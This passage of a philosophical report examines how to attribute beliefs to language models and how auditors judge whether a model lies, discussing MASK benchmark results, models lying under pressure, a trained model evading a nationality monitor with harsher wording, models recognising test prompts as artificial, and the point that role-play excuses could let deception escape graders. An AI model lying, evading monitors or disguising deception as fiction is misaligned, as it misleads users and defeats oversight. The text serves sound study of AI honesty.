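The traffic model reports to the dispatcher that the Mill Bridge is safe, then routes every lorry around it. The model may only partly believe that the bridge is safe, or it may treat the bridge as safe for one task and unsafe for another. Most of the explanations considered so far instead involve something hidden, such as a wish for quiet streets or an internal state that contradicts the spoken answer. An auditor who can attribute partial or divided beliefs can describe the model's behaviour without first having to make it consistent.

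### Believing something in part

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, argues that a belief, like a hot temper, is a pattern of tendencies that a person may have only in part. Being hot-tempered means getting angry easily, staying angry after a quarrel, and so on. Someone who does only some of these things is hot-tempered only up to a point.

Schwitzgebel's example is a man called Joe, who believes there is beer in his fridge. The typical profile of this belief, which Schwitzgebel calls a dispositional stereotype, includes going to the fridge when he wants a beer and feeling surprised if he finds none. No single tendency is necessary or sufficient for the belief. To have a belief is to match its profile closely enough, and in the respects that matter for the purpose at hand.

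Some people match only part of a profile. Ellen learned Spanish at school and agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly uses "anarquista" as a masculine noun when she needs to. We can say she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate about it, but not if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in conversation. Schwitzgebel calls this an in-between case. He thinks that once we have described what Ellen tends to do, think and feel, there is no further fact about what she believes.

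A middling credence wouldn't describe such people. Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch with a friend she sincerely denies it, but when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she sees through his denials. Someone with a credence of 0.5 would be unsure on both occasions, whereas Geraldine is confident at lunch that he doesn't smoke and confident when he comes home that he does.

Some departures from the profile are excused and don't make a belief partial. Joe has an excuse if he is too stingy to tell his guest about the beer in his fridge, as does the Muscovite who keeps quiet about Stalin's purges. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule could separate excused departures from the rest, but a rough guide is that excused ones occur only in particular circumstances. Joe, for example, will act as if he believes there is beer in his fridge again once the guest has left.

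An auditor could apply this guide to the traffic model. If the model reassures dispatchers but warns engineers, it probably believes that the bridge is unsafe and has some reason to keep dispatchers calm. If it reassures everyone and still avoids the bridge, it looks more like an in-between case. But to excuse the reassurance as a lie, the auditor has to attribute another desire to the model and assume that it acts sensibly on that desire. A dispositionalist who readily accepts such excuses can therefore make almost any system look rational, much as an interpretationist can by inventing desires.

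When people, at least, act contrary to what they say, they often aren't lying. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but are disposed to act as though they thought otherwise. He treats these as in-between cases of belief too.

Schwitzgebel thinks that representationalists have trouble with such cases because a representation seems to be either present or absent. But a representationalist could say that Geraldine has two conflicting representations, each guiding her in different moods. Moore and Botterill (2023) argue against Schwitzgebel's account in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*.

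### Rationality in the typical profile

Joe's profile also includes drawing conclusions from the fact that there is beer in his fridge, so it contains some rationality. Schwitzgebel says these profiles capture both how people usually think and how we believe they ought to. If Ellen and Geraldine reasoned correctly, they wouldn't depart from the profiles as they do. But some parts of a profile have little to do with reason. If a man had counted on finding beer and isn't disappointed when there is none, he is odd, but he hasn't reasoned badly.

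Schwitzgebel's profiles also include conscious experiences such as surprise. A system with no consciousness could therefore be an in-between believer at best. To avoid having to settle whether AI systems are conscious, Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, introduces "belief*", which requires everything but the experiences. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if, roughly, it does the following:

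- It consistently says so when asked, and often says so when the fact is relevant to something else.
- It rarely denies it, claims not to know, or denies what straightforwardly follows from it.
- It commonly draws straightforward conclusions from it when they matter to what it is writing.
- It keeps to all this unless it receives evidence against the claim.

Coherence and responsiveness to evidence are both on this list. Schwitzgebel thought that the models of early 2025 met these conditions for common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but not in general. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that it was cobalt. Current models are much better, but the example illustrates the kind of failure he means, in which a model produces the right answer without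 a stable enough pattern of behaviour to count as believing it.

An auditor who wants to test whether a model draws obvious conclusions from its beliefs therefore faces a mild circularity, because drawing such conclusions is part of having a belief. But no single tendency is necessary for belief, so the auditor can attribute beliefs without relying on that one. Suppose a model repeatedly says that every bridge on a list is closed and that the Mill Bridge is on the list. It makes both claims unprompted and withdraws either one when shown evidence against it, but it never concludes that the Mill Bridge is closed. The auditor can credit it with both beliefs based on its other behaviour, and report that it fails to draw the conclusion that follows from them.

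This wouldn't work if the model failed in every respect at once. Schwitzgebel says that tendencies that varied widely in no recognisable pattern would, in the extreme, amount to insanity. Short of that, the auditor can report a poor match to the profile in detail and needn't stop attributing beliefs altogether.

### Priorities that a model reports only in part

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) examined one gap in the profile, between what drives a model's choices and its stated account of what drives them. They described pairs of drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, adherence and durability. The model had to choose the drug that would do more for patients over five years and name the attribute that mattered most. Other versions of the task used public policies and software.

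They then fitted a formula to each model's choices in 400 such problems:

logit Pr(A) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄,

where Pr(A) is the probability that the model chooses option A. Each d is the difference between the two options on one attribute, counting low as −1, medium as 0 and high as 1, and each β is the weight that the attribute carries in the model's choices. The term β₀ allows for a habit of choosing whichever option has the label A.

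Suppose β₀ is 0 and the weights are 1.2 for efficacy, 0.8 for safety, 0.5 for durability and 0.3 for adherence. Drug A is two levels better on efficacy and one level better on adherence, while drug B is one level better on safety and on durability. The total is

1.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.4,

which gives a probability of 0.80 that the model will choose A. Efficacy contributes most in A's favour, so it is the inferred driver of the choice. If the model chooses A and says that adherence mattered most, its report doesn't match.

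Freedman and Toni tested the formula on 100 new problems, using four families of models with and without extended reasoning. It predicted 80.4 percent of the models' choices. The attribute a model named matched the inferred driver only 61.0 percent of the time, ranging from 37 percent for GPT-5-nano choosing software without extended reasoning to 85 percent for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with it. When the researchers replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named the replacement in at most 0.3 percent of cases, so they weren't just naming attributes at random.

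The 61 percent may understate or overstate how well the models understood their own choices. The inferred driver is the attribute that most favours the option the formula *predicted*. The prediction was wrong about a fifth of the time, and in those cases a model that named a reason for its actual choice couldn't match the inferred driver. Even a model that understood its own choices perfectly would therefore have scored only about 80 percent. But an option was often better on just one or two attributes, so a model could often match by naming any attribute in that option's favour.

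Close decisions also explain some of the mismatches. Freedman and Toni compared the models' reports with the attribute that most favoured the option the models had chosen. The mismatch rate was 42 percent in the quarter of cases where the two leading attributes were closest in importance, and 11 percent in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

The better evidence comes from an experiment on 314 cases in which a model's report of what drove its choice disagreed with the driver inferred from the formula. When the researchers removed the inferred driver from the descriptions, the model's choice changed in 59 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent when they removed the attribute the model had named. The formula therefore identified an attribute that affected the choice more often than the model's report did.

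Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have "superficial beliefs". They take the idea from Schwitzgebel, who calls his view superficialism because it makes belief depend on readily observed patterns rather than on underlying mechanisms. A model has a superficial belief in this sense if it chooses as though certain priorities guided it, even if it can only partly report them. Freedman and Toni make this claim only for one narrow kind of decision, and they haven't shown that the priorities connect with anything else the models take to be true.

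The priorities may also not be beliefs at all. A large weight on efficacy could reflect a belief that efficacy benefits patients most, or just a preference for effective drugs. The instruction to choose what is best for patients favours the first interpretation, if the model has adopted that aim.

The method assumes little about rationality. It requires a model to weigh attributes roughly the same way from case to case. Unlike Smolin and Wilder's formula, it allows negative weights, so it could represent a model that preferred dangerous drugs. However, Freedman and Toni left out every pair in which one option was at least as good as the other in all respects, so they couldn't run the simplest test, which is to check whether a model ever picks a plainly worse drug.

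### Information for one task and not another

Saying that someone partly believes something leaves out when they act as if it were true and when they don't. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) imagines a witness to a crime who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups. When she helps a police artist draw the culprit, she just as confidently describes a fat man with no beard. A second witness does the reverse. Both are in between believing and not believing that the culprit had a beard, but the police need to know which witness will pick out bearded men and which will describe one.

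Elga and Rayo propose describing such people with an access table, which lists the information that a person can immediately use for each task. Two of their examples, slightly simplified, look like this:

| Person | Task | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Saying where Beatrice Ogden lives | She lives in apartment 23-H |
| Jack | Naming the person in apartment 23-H | None |
| First witness | Picking the culprit out of a line-up | He had a thin, bearded face |
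| First witness | Helping an artist to draw the culprit | He had a fat, beardless face |

Jack's memory is like a printed phone book, in which it is easy to find a number from a name but very slow to find a name from a number. The witness has a worse problem, because the information she can use for one task contradicts the information she can use for the other. This is fragmentation, the division of someone's beliefs into sets that guide them in different contexts and may not agree. Elga and Rayo don't claim that each row of the table corresponds to a separate part of the brain.

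They keep the principle of charity but apply it one row at a time. They expect a person to do what would satisfy her desires, given the information in the row for her current task. In the version they prefer, each row contains a set of credences, and the rational choice is the one with the highest expected utility by those credences. Their companion paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, adds a "local coherence assumption", which guarantees that obvious logical facts become available to people as their attention shifts. The witness therefore behaves sensibly in each task even though she contradicts herself overall.

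The same goes for the traffic model if the bridge is safe according to the information it uses to answer dispatchers and unsafe according to the information it uses to plan routes. We can then make sense of both its answer and its detours without supposing that it is lying or cares about noise.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that fragmentation attributes ignorance to people who have only reasoned badly. Suppose the rules of chess and the position on the board together entail that one move is better than another, and a weak player chooses the worse one. If each of the player's fragments contains everything that follows from it, the fragment that guided the choice must have lacked either the rules or the position. But the player took both into account. Assuming only that each fragment contains what obviously follows from it may avoid this problem, since it is rarely obvious which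 chess move is better.

The difference between ignorance and bad reasoning matters to an auditor because a fix for one may not work for the other. If the traffic model sends a heavy lorry over the bridge because its route planning has no access to the inspection report, putting the report in the planning prompt should help. If the report was already in the prompt and the model drew the wrong conclusion from it, supplying it again probably won't help.

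### Limiting the number of fragments

An interpreter who can add fragments freely can explain away any inconsistency. If a model is asked whether a bridge is safe and answers yes on Monday and no on Tuesday, the interpreter can give it one fragment for Mondays and another for Tuesdays. If every answer gets its own fragment, no model can contradict itself within a fragment.

Elga and Rayo recognise this danger. A table whose rows are too specific merely lists what someone is disposed to do and explains nothing. They want the rows to be specific enough to account for as many of a person's rational dispositions as possible, but broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description. They don't say exactly how specific the rows should be, but predictions about new cases can help us decide.

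Suppose we give the traffic model 50 questions about the bridge and 50 routes to plan, and it treats the bridge as safe in 45 answers and 15 routes. If we say that it believes the bridge is safe, we account for 60 of the 100 results. If we say that it has one fragment for answering, which believes the bridge is safe, and another for planning, which believes it is unsafe, we account for 45 + 35 = 80. With 100 fragments, one for each result, we can account for all of them.

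We then give the model 100 new prompts of the same two kinds. The table with 100 fragments has no row for any of them, so it can't predict the results. If two fragments again account for about 80 results and a single belief for about 60, we have good evidence of the division. The other 20 or so results are mistakes or noise, and we should report them as such instead of adding fragments to explain them.

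We also have to define the fragments without referring to the results. "When it is planning a route" is acceptable because anyone can tell in advance which prompts it covers. "When it is in a cautious mood" would fit any result if the only sign of caution were that the model avoided the bridge.

Smolin and Wilder ran a test of this kind when they compared one estimate per case with two. Their result is evidence against a division between answering and choosing in the models and tasks they studied, but not against other divisions, such as those between subjects or between languages.

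Another test is to tell the model that an engineer has found a second crack, then check whether its answers and its routes change. If only the routes change, the two tasks draw on separate information. If both change, the tasks share at least some information, and the original mismatch probably has another cause.

Even good evidence that a model's beliefs are fragmented doesn't show that the model is rational as a whole. The auditor can report that the model is coherent within each task but incoherent between tasks. A dispatcher who relies on the spoken answer will be misled in either case.

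### Who holds the belief?

We can also remove a contradiction by assigning its two halves to different believers. This is tempting with language models because it is so unclear what the believer is.

According to Beckmann and Butlin, one of Chalmers's reasons for rejecting the model itself as the believer is that it doesn't change during a conversation. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may pass between computers in New York, Texas and California, and each computer may serve many conversations at once. The philosopher Jonathan Birch takes such facts to show that the lasting character we seem to talk to is an illusion. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* disputes this conclusion. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares such a character to an online shopping cart, which also runs on many computers but is still real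 and keeps track of what we put in it.

In his Simons Foundation abstract, Chalmers describes the systems we talk to as "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". Such a thread can continue even if the company switches models partway through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think the switch would replace one mind with another, because the new model couldn't use the information the old one had been carrying forward. For example, when Claude had to write a line of verse to rhyme with "grab it", a feature representing "rabbit" was active before Claude had written the first word of that line. A different model would have to process the transcript from the beginning and might end the line with "habit" instead.

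A switch like this could change what is believed without changing a word of the conversation. Suppose the first model tells the dispatcher that the bridge is safe while representing it internally as cracked. Its replacement has only the transcript, so it may believe the bridge is safe.

### Actors and characters

According to *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), the believer might instead be a character that the model plays and refines as the conversation goes on. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan adds that a system may play a distribution of characters at once. After a few lines, for example, the text may suit a careful engineer and a careless one equally well. If we then generate the next answer twice and get "unsafe" and "safe", no believer has contradicted itself, because the conversation hadn't yet determined which engineer was speaking.

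*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) replies that comparisons with role play usually presuppose someone who is playing the role. An actor who plays a doctor has beliefs about medicine, whatever the script says. The article suggests attributing limited beliefs that come in degrees to language models, rather than treating them only as performers.

Beckmann and Butlin think that some characters are stable enough to be believers. They cite a study by Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles, such as analyst and ghost, and recorded the models' activations. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70 percent of the variation between roles. In all three, the main dimension ran from roles similar to the usual helpful assistant to roles such as ghosts and demons. The models also seem to settle into a few personas that they don't easily leave.

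Their own experiment used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into a persona that claims to be conscious. They altered the activations stored from the model's earlier replies, without changing the transcript, and asked "Who are you?" ten times. The unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the altered one always called itself a "language model". This was a preliminary test on one model, but it suggests that a persona persists partly through stored activations and not only through the text of the transcript.

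They end up with three candidates for the believer. One is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation. Another is the part of a conversation in which a single persona is active. The third is the set of mechanisms in the model that produce a persona wherever it appears, so that one helpful assistant is present in many conversations at once. The choice between these candidates, or between any of them and the weights, affects what an auditor will count as a contradiction:

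| Believer | The assistant gives opposite answers in two conversations | The persona changes during a conversation, and the answer with it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | One believer contradicts itself | One believer changes its answer |
| The virtual instance | Two believers disagree | One believer changes its answer |
| A persona within one conversation | Two believers disagree | Two believers disagree |
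| A persona across all conversations | One believer contradicts itself | Two believers disagree |

Beckmann and Butlin don't think the contradiction in the bottom row is very serious. If two users tell the same persona different things about recent events, its branches have different evidence. They compare this to one person believing different things at different times. The comparison is reasonable when the evidence differs, but it wouldn't justify opposite answers to the same question on the same evidence.

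### Choosing a believer without assuming coherence

Philosophers often use coherence to decide which of these things is the believer. Chalmers includes it among his criteria. Goldstein and Lederman look for something whose behaviour we can predict by attributing a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. Beckmann and Butlin see it as a point in favour of personas that their dispositions fit together. This suits the aim of finding something worth calling a mind, but an auditor who chooses the most coherent candidate and then tests it for coherence has largely decided the result in advance.

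Suppose a model denies being conscious at the start of a conversation and insists that it is conscious by the end, after only gentle encouragement from the user. If the believer is the virtual instance, it has changed its mind without good evidence, which an auditor might want to know. If the believer is the persona, one believer has replaced another and neither has been irrational. Beckmann and Butlin discuss the railway worker Phineas Gage, whose personality changed radically after an iron rod went through his brain. We normally say that one man survived and changed. They add that the new persona, like Gage after his accident, keeps access to what came before. That seems a good reason to hold it to what the earlier persona said, at least if it has learned nothing new.

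It is safer to decide what counts as the believer before the test, and to base that decision on the purpose of the audit. A city buying the traffic model needs to know whether the model will give every dispatcher the same answer, so it should compare conversations, whatever philosophers decide about minds. Someone relying on the model for a single day's routes should look for contradictions within one conversation. Even a single conversation may be too broad for some purposes, since Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment suggests that a model's estimate can shift with each new piece of reasoning.

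Evidence from inside the model can also help to tell believers apart without assuming that any of them is coherent. Beckmann and Butlin cite one study in which a direction that marks claims as true changed with the persona, and another in which models played historical figures convincingly while their representations of truth stayed largely the same. They suggest that the historical figures were shallow roles and that personas are deeper. If a model playing Charles Darwin still marks modern genetics as true, there is little reason to think the role has its own beliefs. There is a much better case for a second believer if the mark changes with the character and the new mark guides what the model does next.

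## Judging whether a model believes what it says

The traffic model calls the Mill Bridge safe but sends lorries around it. A partial belief, fragmented beliefs or a change of persona could each explain this without the model lying. To call the answer a lie, an auditor has to show that the model believed the bridge was unsafe when it called it safe.

### How much a charge of deception assumes

An auditor can bring several charges against a false answer, and they differ in how much they assume about the model:

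| Charge | What has to be true of the model |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Only that its answer is false |
| Honest mistake | It believes the answer |
| Lie | It believes otherwise while giving the answer, and means the listener to accept it |
| Strategic deception | It also wants some outcome, and gives the answer because of what the listener will then believe |

To lie, a model must keep believing one thing while it writes the opposite. To deceive strategically, it must also have an aim, a view of what the listener thinks, and a sensible way to achieve the aim. Davidson and Dennett expected any rational agent's beliefs, aims and actions to fit together in this way, so someone who accuses a model of deception credits it with more rationality than someone who accuses it of a mistake. If the model's beliefs are unstable or don't guide what it says, the accusation is wrong, however much harm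 the answer does.

Researchers define lying differently. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, follow a philosophical definition, on which a liar says something that differs from what they believe and intends the receiver to accept it as true. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, leave out the intention but require the model to hold the contrary belief in the context where it lies. They note that some earlier studies count a model as lying if it holds the contrary belief in any context. That definition would wrongly count some of a fragmented believer's sincere statements as lies. For example, Elga and Rayo's witness would be lying to the police artist because she picks out a different kind of man in line-ups, although she is sincere both times.

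### Two opposite mistakes

An interpreter who assumes that a model has stable beliefs may mistake inconsistency for lying. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that flips two coins. One determines whether the program says it will trade on inside information, and the other determines whether it says it will admit this to the user. In a quarter of the runs, the program says it will make the trade and won't admit it. This looks like a cover-up, but the first flip has no effect on the second.

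Language models also choose their words partly by chance. Suppose we ask a model to think of a number between 1 and 10 and reply only "DONE". Later we ask for the number, and it says 7 in one run and 3 in another. If the program always picked the most probable word until we asked for the number, the two runs were identical up to that point, so the model can't have secretly chosen 7 in one and 3 in the other. It hadn't chosen a number before we asked, so neither answer was a lie about its choice.

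The opposite mistake is to assume sincerity and take a deceiver's false statements for its beliefs. Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences that a speaker holds true, but a liar asserts sentences that it doesn't hold true. If the traffic model lies to every dispatcher, engineer and inspector that the bridge is safe, however they word the question, an interpreter may conclude that it has a stable, false belief.

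An auditor who demands a lot of consistency before attributing a belief to a model will excuse a deceptive model that tells different people different things. Readily inferring a hidden belief from conflicting answers avoids this mistake, but makes the auditor more likely to accuse a merely confused model of deception.

### Comparing a belief with a statement made under pressure

MASK, which Ren and colleagues released in 2025, is a widely used test of whether models contradict their own beliefs. It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where the truth gets in the way of its task, such as drafting a press statement for someone who would prefer a different figure. The test then works as follows:

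1. The researchers record what the model says under pressure.
2. In neutral conversations, they ask the model about the proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they conclude that the model has no belief.
3. A second model works out what each reply says about the proposition, and a program compares the statement with the belief. A mismatch counts as a lie.

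When people labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts agreed with the automated ones 86.4 percent of the time.

Among the models of early 2025, Grok 2 lied on 63 percent of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 27 percent. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest, partly because a model with no consistent belief can't lie on this definition. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied on only 13 percent of the examples but was explicitly honest on only 14 percent. On the other 73 percent it was evasive or had no consistent belief. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases without a belief, the trend towards dishonesty in larger models was weaker but still there.

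A model must therefore be consistent to count as lying, so it can improve its honesty score by being inconsistent. The company behind the public leaderboard acknowledges in Scale Labs' *MASK* that the score rises for models whose beliefs are unclear. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) adds a second score that counts only the cases where the testers could identify what the model knew.

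The consistency checks give some protection against mistaking inconsistency for a lie, since a model that answers at random will usually fail them. But they apply only to the belief, and the ordinary score rests on a single statement under pressure. A stricter version runs each pressure prompt ten times and counts the model as lying if it lies even once. If chance makes a model contradict its belief in 5 percent of runs, the probability that it will do so at least once in ten is

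1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

This is a sensible standard for a city that needs every answer to be true, but failing it is poor evidence that the model meant to deceive anyone.

MASK does not guard against the opposite mistake, because it assumes that a model says what it believes when nothing pushes it to do otherwise. Von Klinski and colleagues assume the same when they take five matching answers from the ordinary assistant as its default belief. A traffic model that called the bridge safe both under pressure and in neutral conversations would count as honest but inaccurate, even if it knew about the crack. In 27 percent of the leaderboard's private examples, the testers ask no belief questions because the prompt supplies the facts, so they have to assume that the model believes what the prompt says.

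MASK also doesn't check whether the model intends to deceive. Ren and colleagues say they built that intention into the examples instead. It isn't always clear that the model is asserting anything. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes an automated detector that produced 13 false alarms on one part of MASK. In 11 of them, the model had only continued a user's draft containing a false claim, for example that George Washington Carver "is best known for inventing peanut butter". The detector treated continuing the draft as making the claim, while the MASK judge classified the model as not committed to it.

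Ren and colleagues checked the procedure by following GPT-4o's replies with a question meant to remove the pressure, which asked whether it had lied. Excluding evasive replies, its answers agreed with the MASK verdicts 83.6 percent of the time. By their figures, about two thirds of GPT-4o's non-evasive replies were lies, so a model that always confessed would have agreed about 67 percent of the time. GPT-4o did better than that, but the check still relies on the model to answer the follow-up question sincerely.

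### Planning to mislead, or just responding to a cue

Smith and colleagues want to identify deception that a model chooses for its effect on someone's beliefs. Animals that mislead others by instinct or habit fall between their examples of the stick insect and the bluffing poker player. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may understand that it is fooling its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Habit is the more likely explanation if the dog keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it.

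The same doubt arises with models. In one study that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. It may have been planning to get around the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording without representing the reason for it. Smith and colleagues expect that it acquired a habit, because the training was so narrow.

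They would test this by changing what the model believes about its audience and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Shkolnikov proposes a similar test for a model that has been trading shares. Denying an illegal trade it made would protect its profits, while confessing to one it didn't make would gain it nothing. A model that is prone to false statements in general should make both the false denial and the false confession, while a model that lies for advantage should mostly make the false denial. In experiments on two families of models, Shkolnikov found some deceptive-looking behaviour that didn't depend on any advantage. But in other cases, changing what the recipient knew changed how strongly the model favoured a misleading answer.

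This is an encouraging reply to Smith and colleagues, since it suggests that experiments can sometimes separate strategy from habit. Shkolnikov adds that even a strategic lie needn't come from the model's own aim, because the prompt or the training data may have supplied the strategy. Where the strategy came from matters for deciding whether the model is an independent schemer, but it matters less to a dispatcher, who is misled either way.

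### Is a model lying when it plays a liar?

Developers train most models to be honest assistants, so researchers who want examples of deception often put the model in a fictional scene. In one MASK prompt that Smith and colleagues reproduce, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. The prompt implies that there has been a security breach and that the agent could hide it. The President then asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro began its reply with "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight" and then assured the President that everything was secure.

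This is a lie under MASK's rules. Smith and colleagues doubt it, because the stage directions suggest that the model was writing fiction, and a novelist doesn't lie by inventing a dishonest character. Whether it is a lie depends partly on who is speaking. The agent in the story deceives the President, but the model may not be trying to deceive the person who typed the prompt.

To find out whether models take such scenes seriously, Smith and colleagues showed several of Google's models the system prompts from MASK (the instructions that set up each scene) and, for comparison, prompts from real applications. They asked each model whether it would be likely to see each prompt in real use. Every model except Gemma 3 27B judged most parts of MASK much less plausible than the real prompts, and larger, newer models were generally the most sceptical. The question itself might have aroused suspicion,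 so they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro only for the most likely job of each prompt's writer. It very often answered AI safety researcher or engineer for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a model may recognise a scene as artificial when asked, even if it had not considered the matter while playing the part. The stage directions are better evidence of what it considered at the time, but only for the replies that contain them.

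Another apparent deception may come from an instruction that restricted the answer's format. In an early version of one test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help them build a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which looks like a lie, but then explained that it was deliberately obstructing the user. A competent deceiver wouldn't reveal this, so Gemma may have been trying to refuse in the only format the user allowed. It may also have been trying to deceive the user and doing it badly.

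*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used truth probes to examine models' internal representations while they played ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. Given only a written description of a character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as that character every time. But the probe ratings changed little, and the probes still rated the character's false beliefs, such as the belief that the "luminiferous aether" carries light, as mostly false.

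Different kinds of training had very different effects. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, training Llama on 300 answers in character raised the score for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. A more thorough method, which also trained the model on the character's outlook and descriptions of itself, raised it by 0.12. Models trained with the more thorough method defended the character's beliefs 62 percent of the time when challenged, compared with 14 percent for those trained only on the answers. Training that makes a model broadly harmful produced the largest change, 0.28, on claims that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible.

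If the probes are reliable, a model playing Darwin from a written description doesn't believe what it says about the aether. It therefore meets the belief condition for lying, whether or not anyone is supposed to take its statements literally. This rules out the excuse that the model was sincere, but it could still be excused as telling a story.

### How companies use MASK

The decision about role play can greatly change a published score. In 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, said it would deploy a model only if it was dishonest on fewer than half of the MASK examples. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes this rule and objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. Its coda reports that xAI soon released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. xAI argued that few people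 would use the model as a general assistant.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives rates of 43 percent for Grok 4 and 27 percent for Grok 4.20 on a modified MASK. For its next models the company switched to a version called MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count a reply as a lie if the model is obviously role-playing and aware of it. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 0.67 percent for Grok 4.5 and 1.90 percent for Grok 4.6. These are different models from the earlier ones, so the fall from 27 percent combines a change in the models with a change in the rule.

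The new rule addresses Smith and colleagues' objection, but it raises the risk of the opposite mistake, which is missing real deception. If a grader excuses every reply that reads like fiction, a deceptive model could escape detection by adding a few stage directions. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* says the company now tracks the result as an indicator for release rather than as a pass or a fail.

Others use MASK to compare models or to test ways of making them more honest. The best scores on the public leaderboard are about 96 percent. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6 to 81.2 percent by altering its activations while it generated text.

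A MASK score is less informative about any single reply. Smith and colleagues describe a prompt in which a church's staff know about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether they are aware of any rodents. The model said yes, then invented a pest-control company and claimed that the rodents kept well away from the sanctuary. MASK marked the reply as honest because it checked only the claim about the staff's awareness. Smith and colleagues think that such errors matter less when comparing models, since the differences between them should still show.

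### Prompts that change what a model believes

MASK compares what a model says in one context with what it says in another, so the comparison is fair only if the pressure prompt does not change the model's belief. Ren and colleagues therefore avoided prompts that present new evidence for a false claim. Smith and colleagues argue that a prompt can change a belief without offering evidence.

They gave Google's Gemini system prompts identifying it as Qwen, another company's model. Most of these prompts simply stated the assistant's name or who had trained it. After some conversation they told it, "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" With system prompts from MASK, this request almost always made Gemini drop the character and identify itself correctly. With the Qwen prompts, Gemini usually kept claiming to be Qwen. It gave up the claim only after long questioning with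 convincing evidence, or in response to contrived prompts designed to override its instructions.

Without the system prompt, Gemini would have named Google when asked who it was. A test that compared the two answers would classify "I am Qwen" as a lie. Smith and colleagues think it is better to say that the prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, so its answer was false but sincere.

They considered whether Gemini was just obeying its system prompt. If so, they argue, it should have held on to the role just as firmly when told to "pretend" to be Qwen or to play someone implausible, but it gave up both roles easily. This isn't decisive, because "Stop roleplaying" cancels an instruction to pretend but doesn't clearly cancel an instruction to present oneself as Qwen, and one of their prompts said how the assistant should explain its origins if a user asked. A model that took itself to be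 Gemini under orders to use another name might have behaved the same way.

We could also use a truth probe on "I am Gemini" and give the model a task whose right answer depends on which company made the model, running both tests with and without the system prompt. If the probe's reading and the model's answer both changed with the prompt, the case that the prompt had given the model a new belief would be much stronger.

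### Two unknowns at once

Smith and colleagues take an interpretationist view of belief. If we know any two of a rational agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. We usually have a good idea of what animals want. For example, if a hungry fox digs in one corner of a field, it probably believes there is food there.

We often know neither what a language model believes nor what it wants. The refused bet raised the same problem, but deception makes it worse because a deceiver chooses its words to hide both. An auditor therefore needs independent evidence of an aim or a belief.

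*Just Ask Jev* suggests how much knowing a model's aim can help in detecting deception. Its detector scored 0.926 on a set of deceptive and honest replies, where the score is the chance that it ranks a random deceptive reply above a random honest one. The score rose to 0.976 when the researchers also gave the detector the deceptive goal, and by only another 0.003 when they then added the true answer. The goal was written out in these examples, but an auditor usually has to infer it.

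A chatbot is also hard to judge because it does little except talk. If a person claims to be penniless and then buys a yacht, the purchase is evidence that they didn't believe the claim. If a chatbot says one thing and later says another, neither statement is obviously better evidence of what it believes. The traffic model is easier to judge because its detours have consequences that its answers don't.

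### Trying to get around the problem

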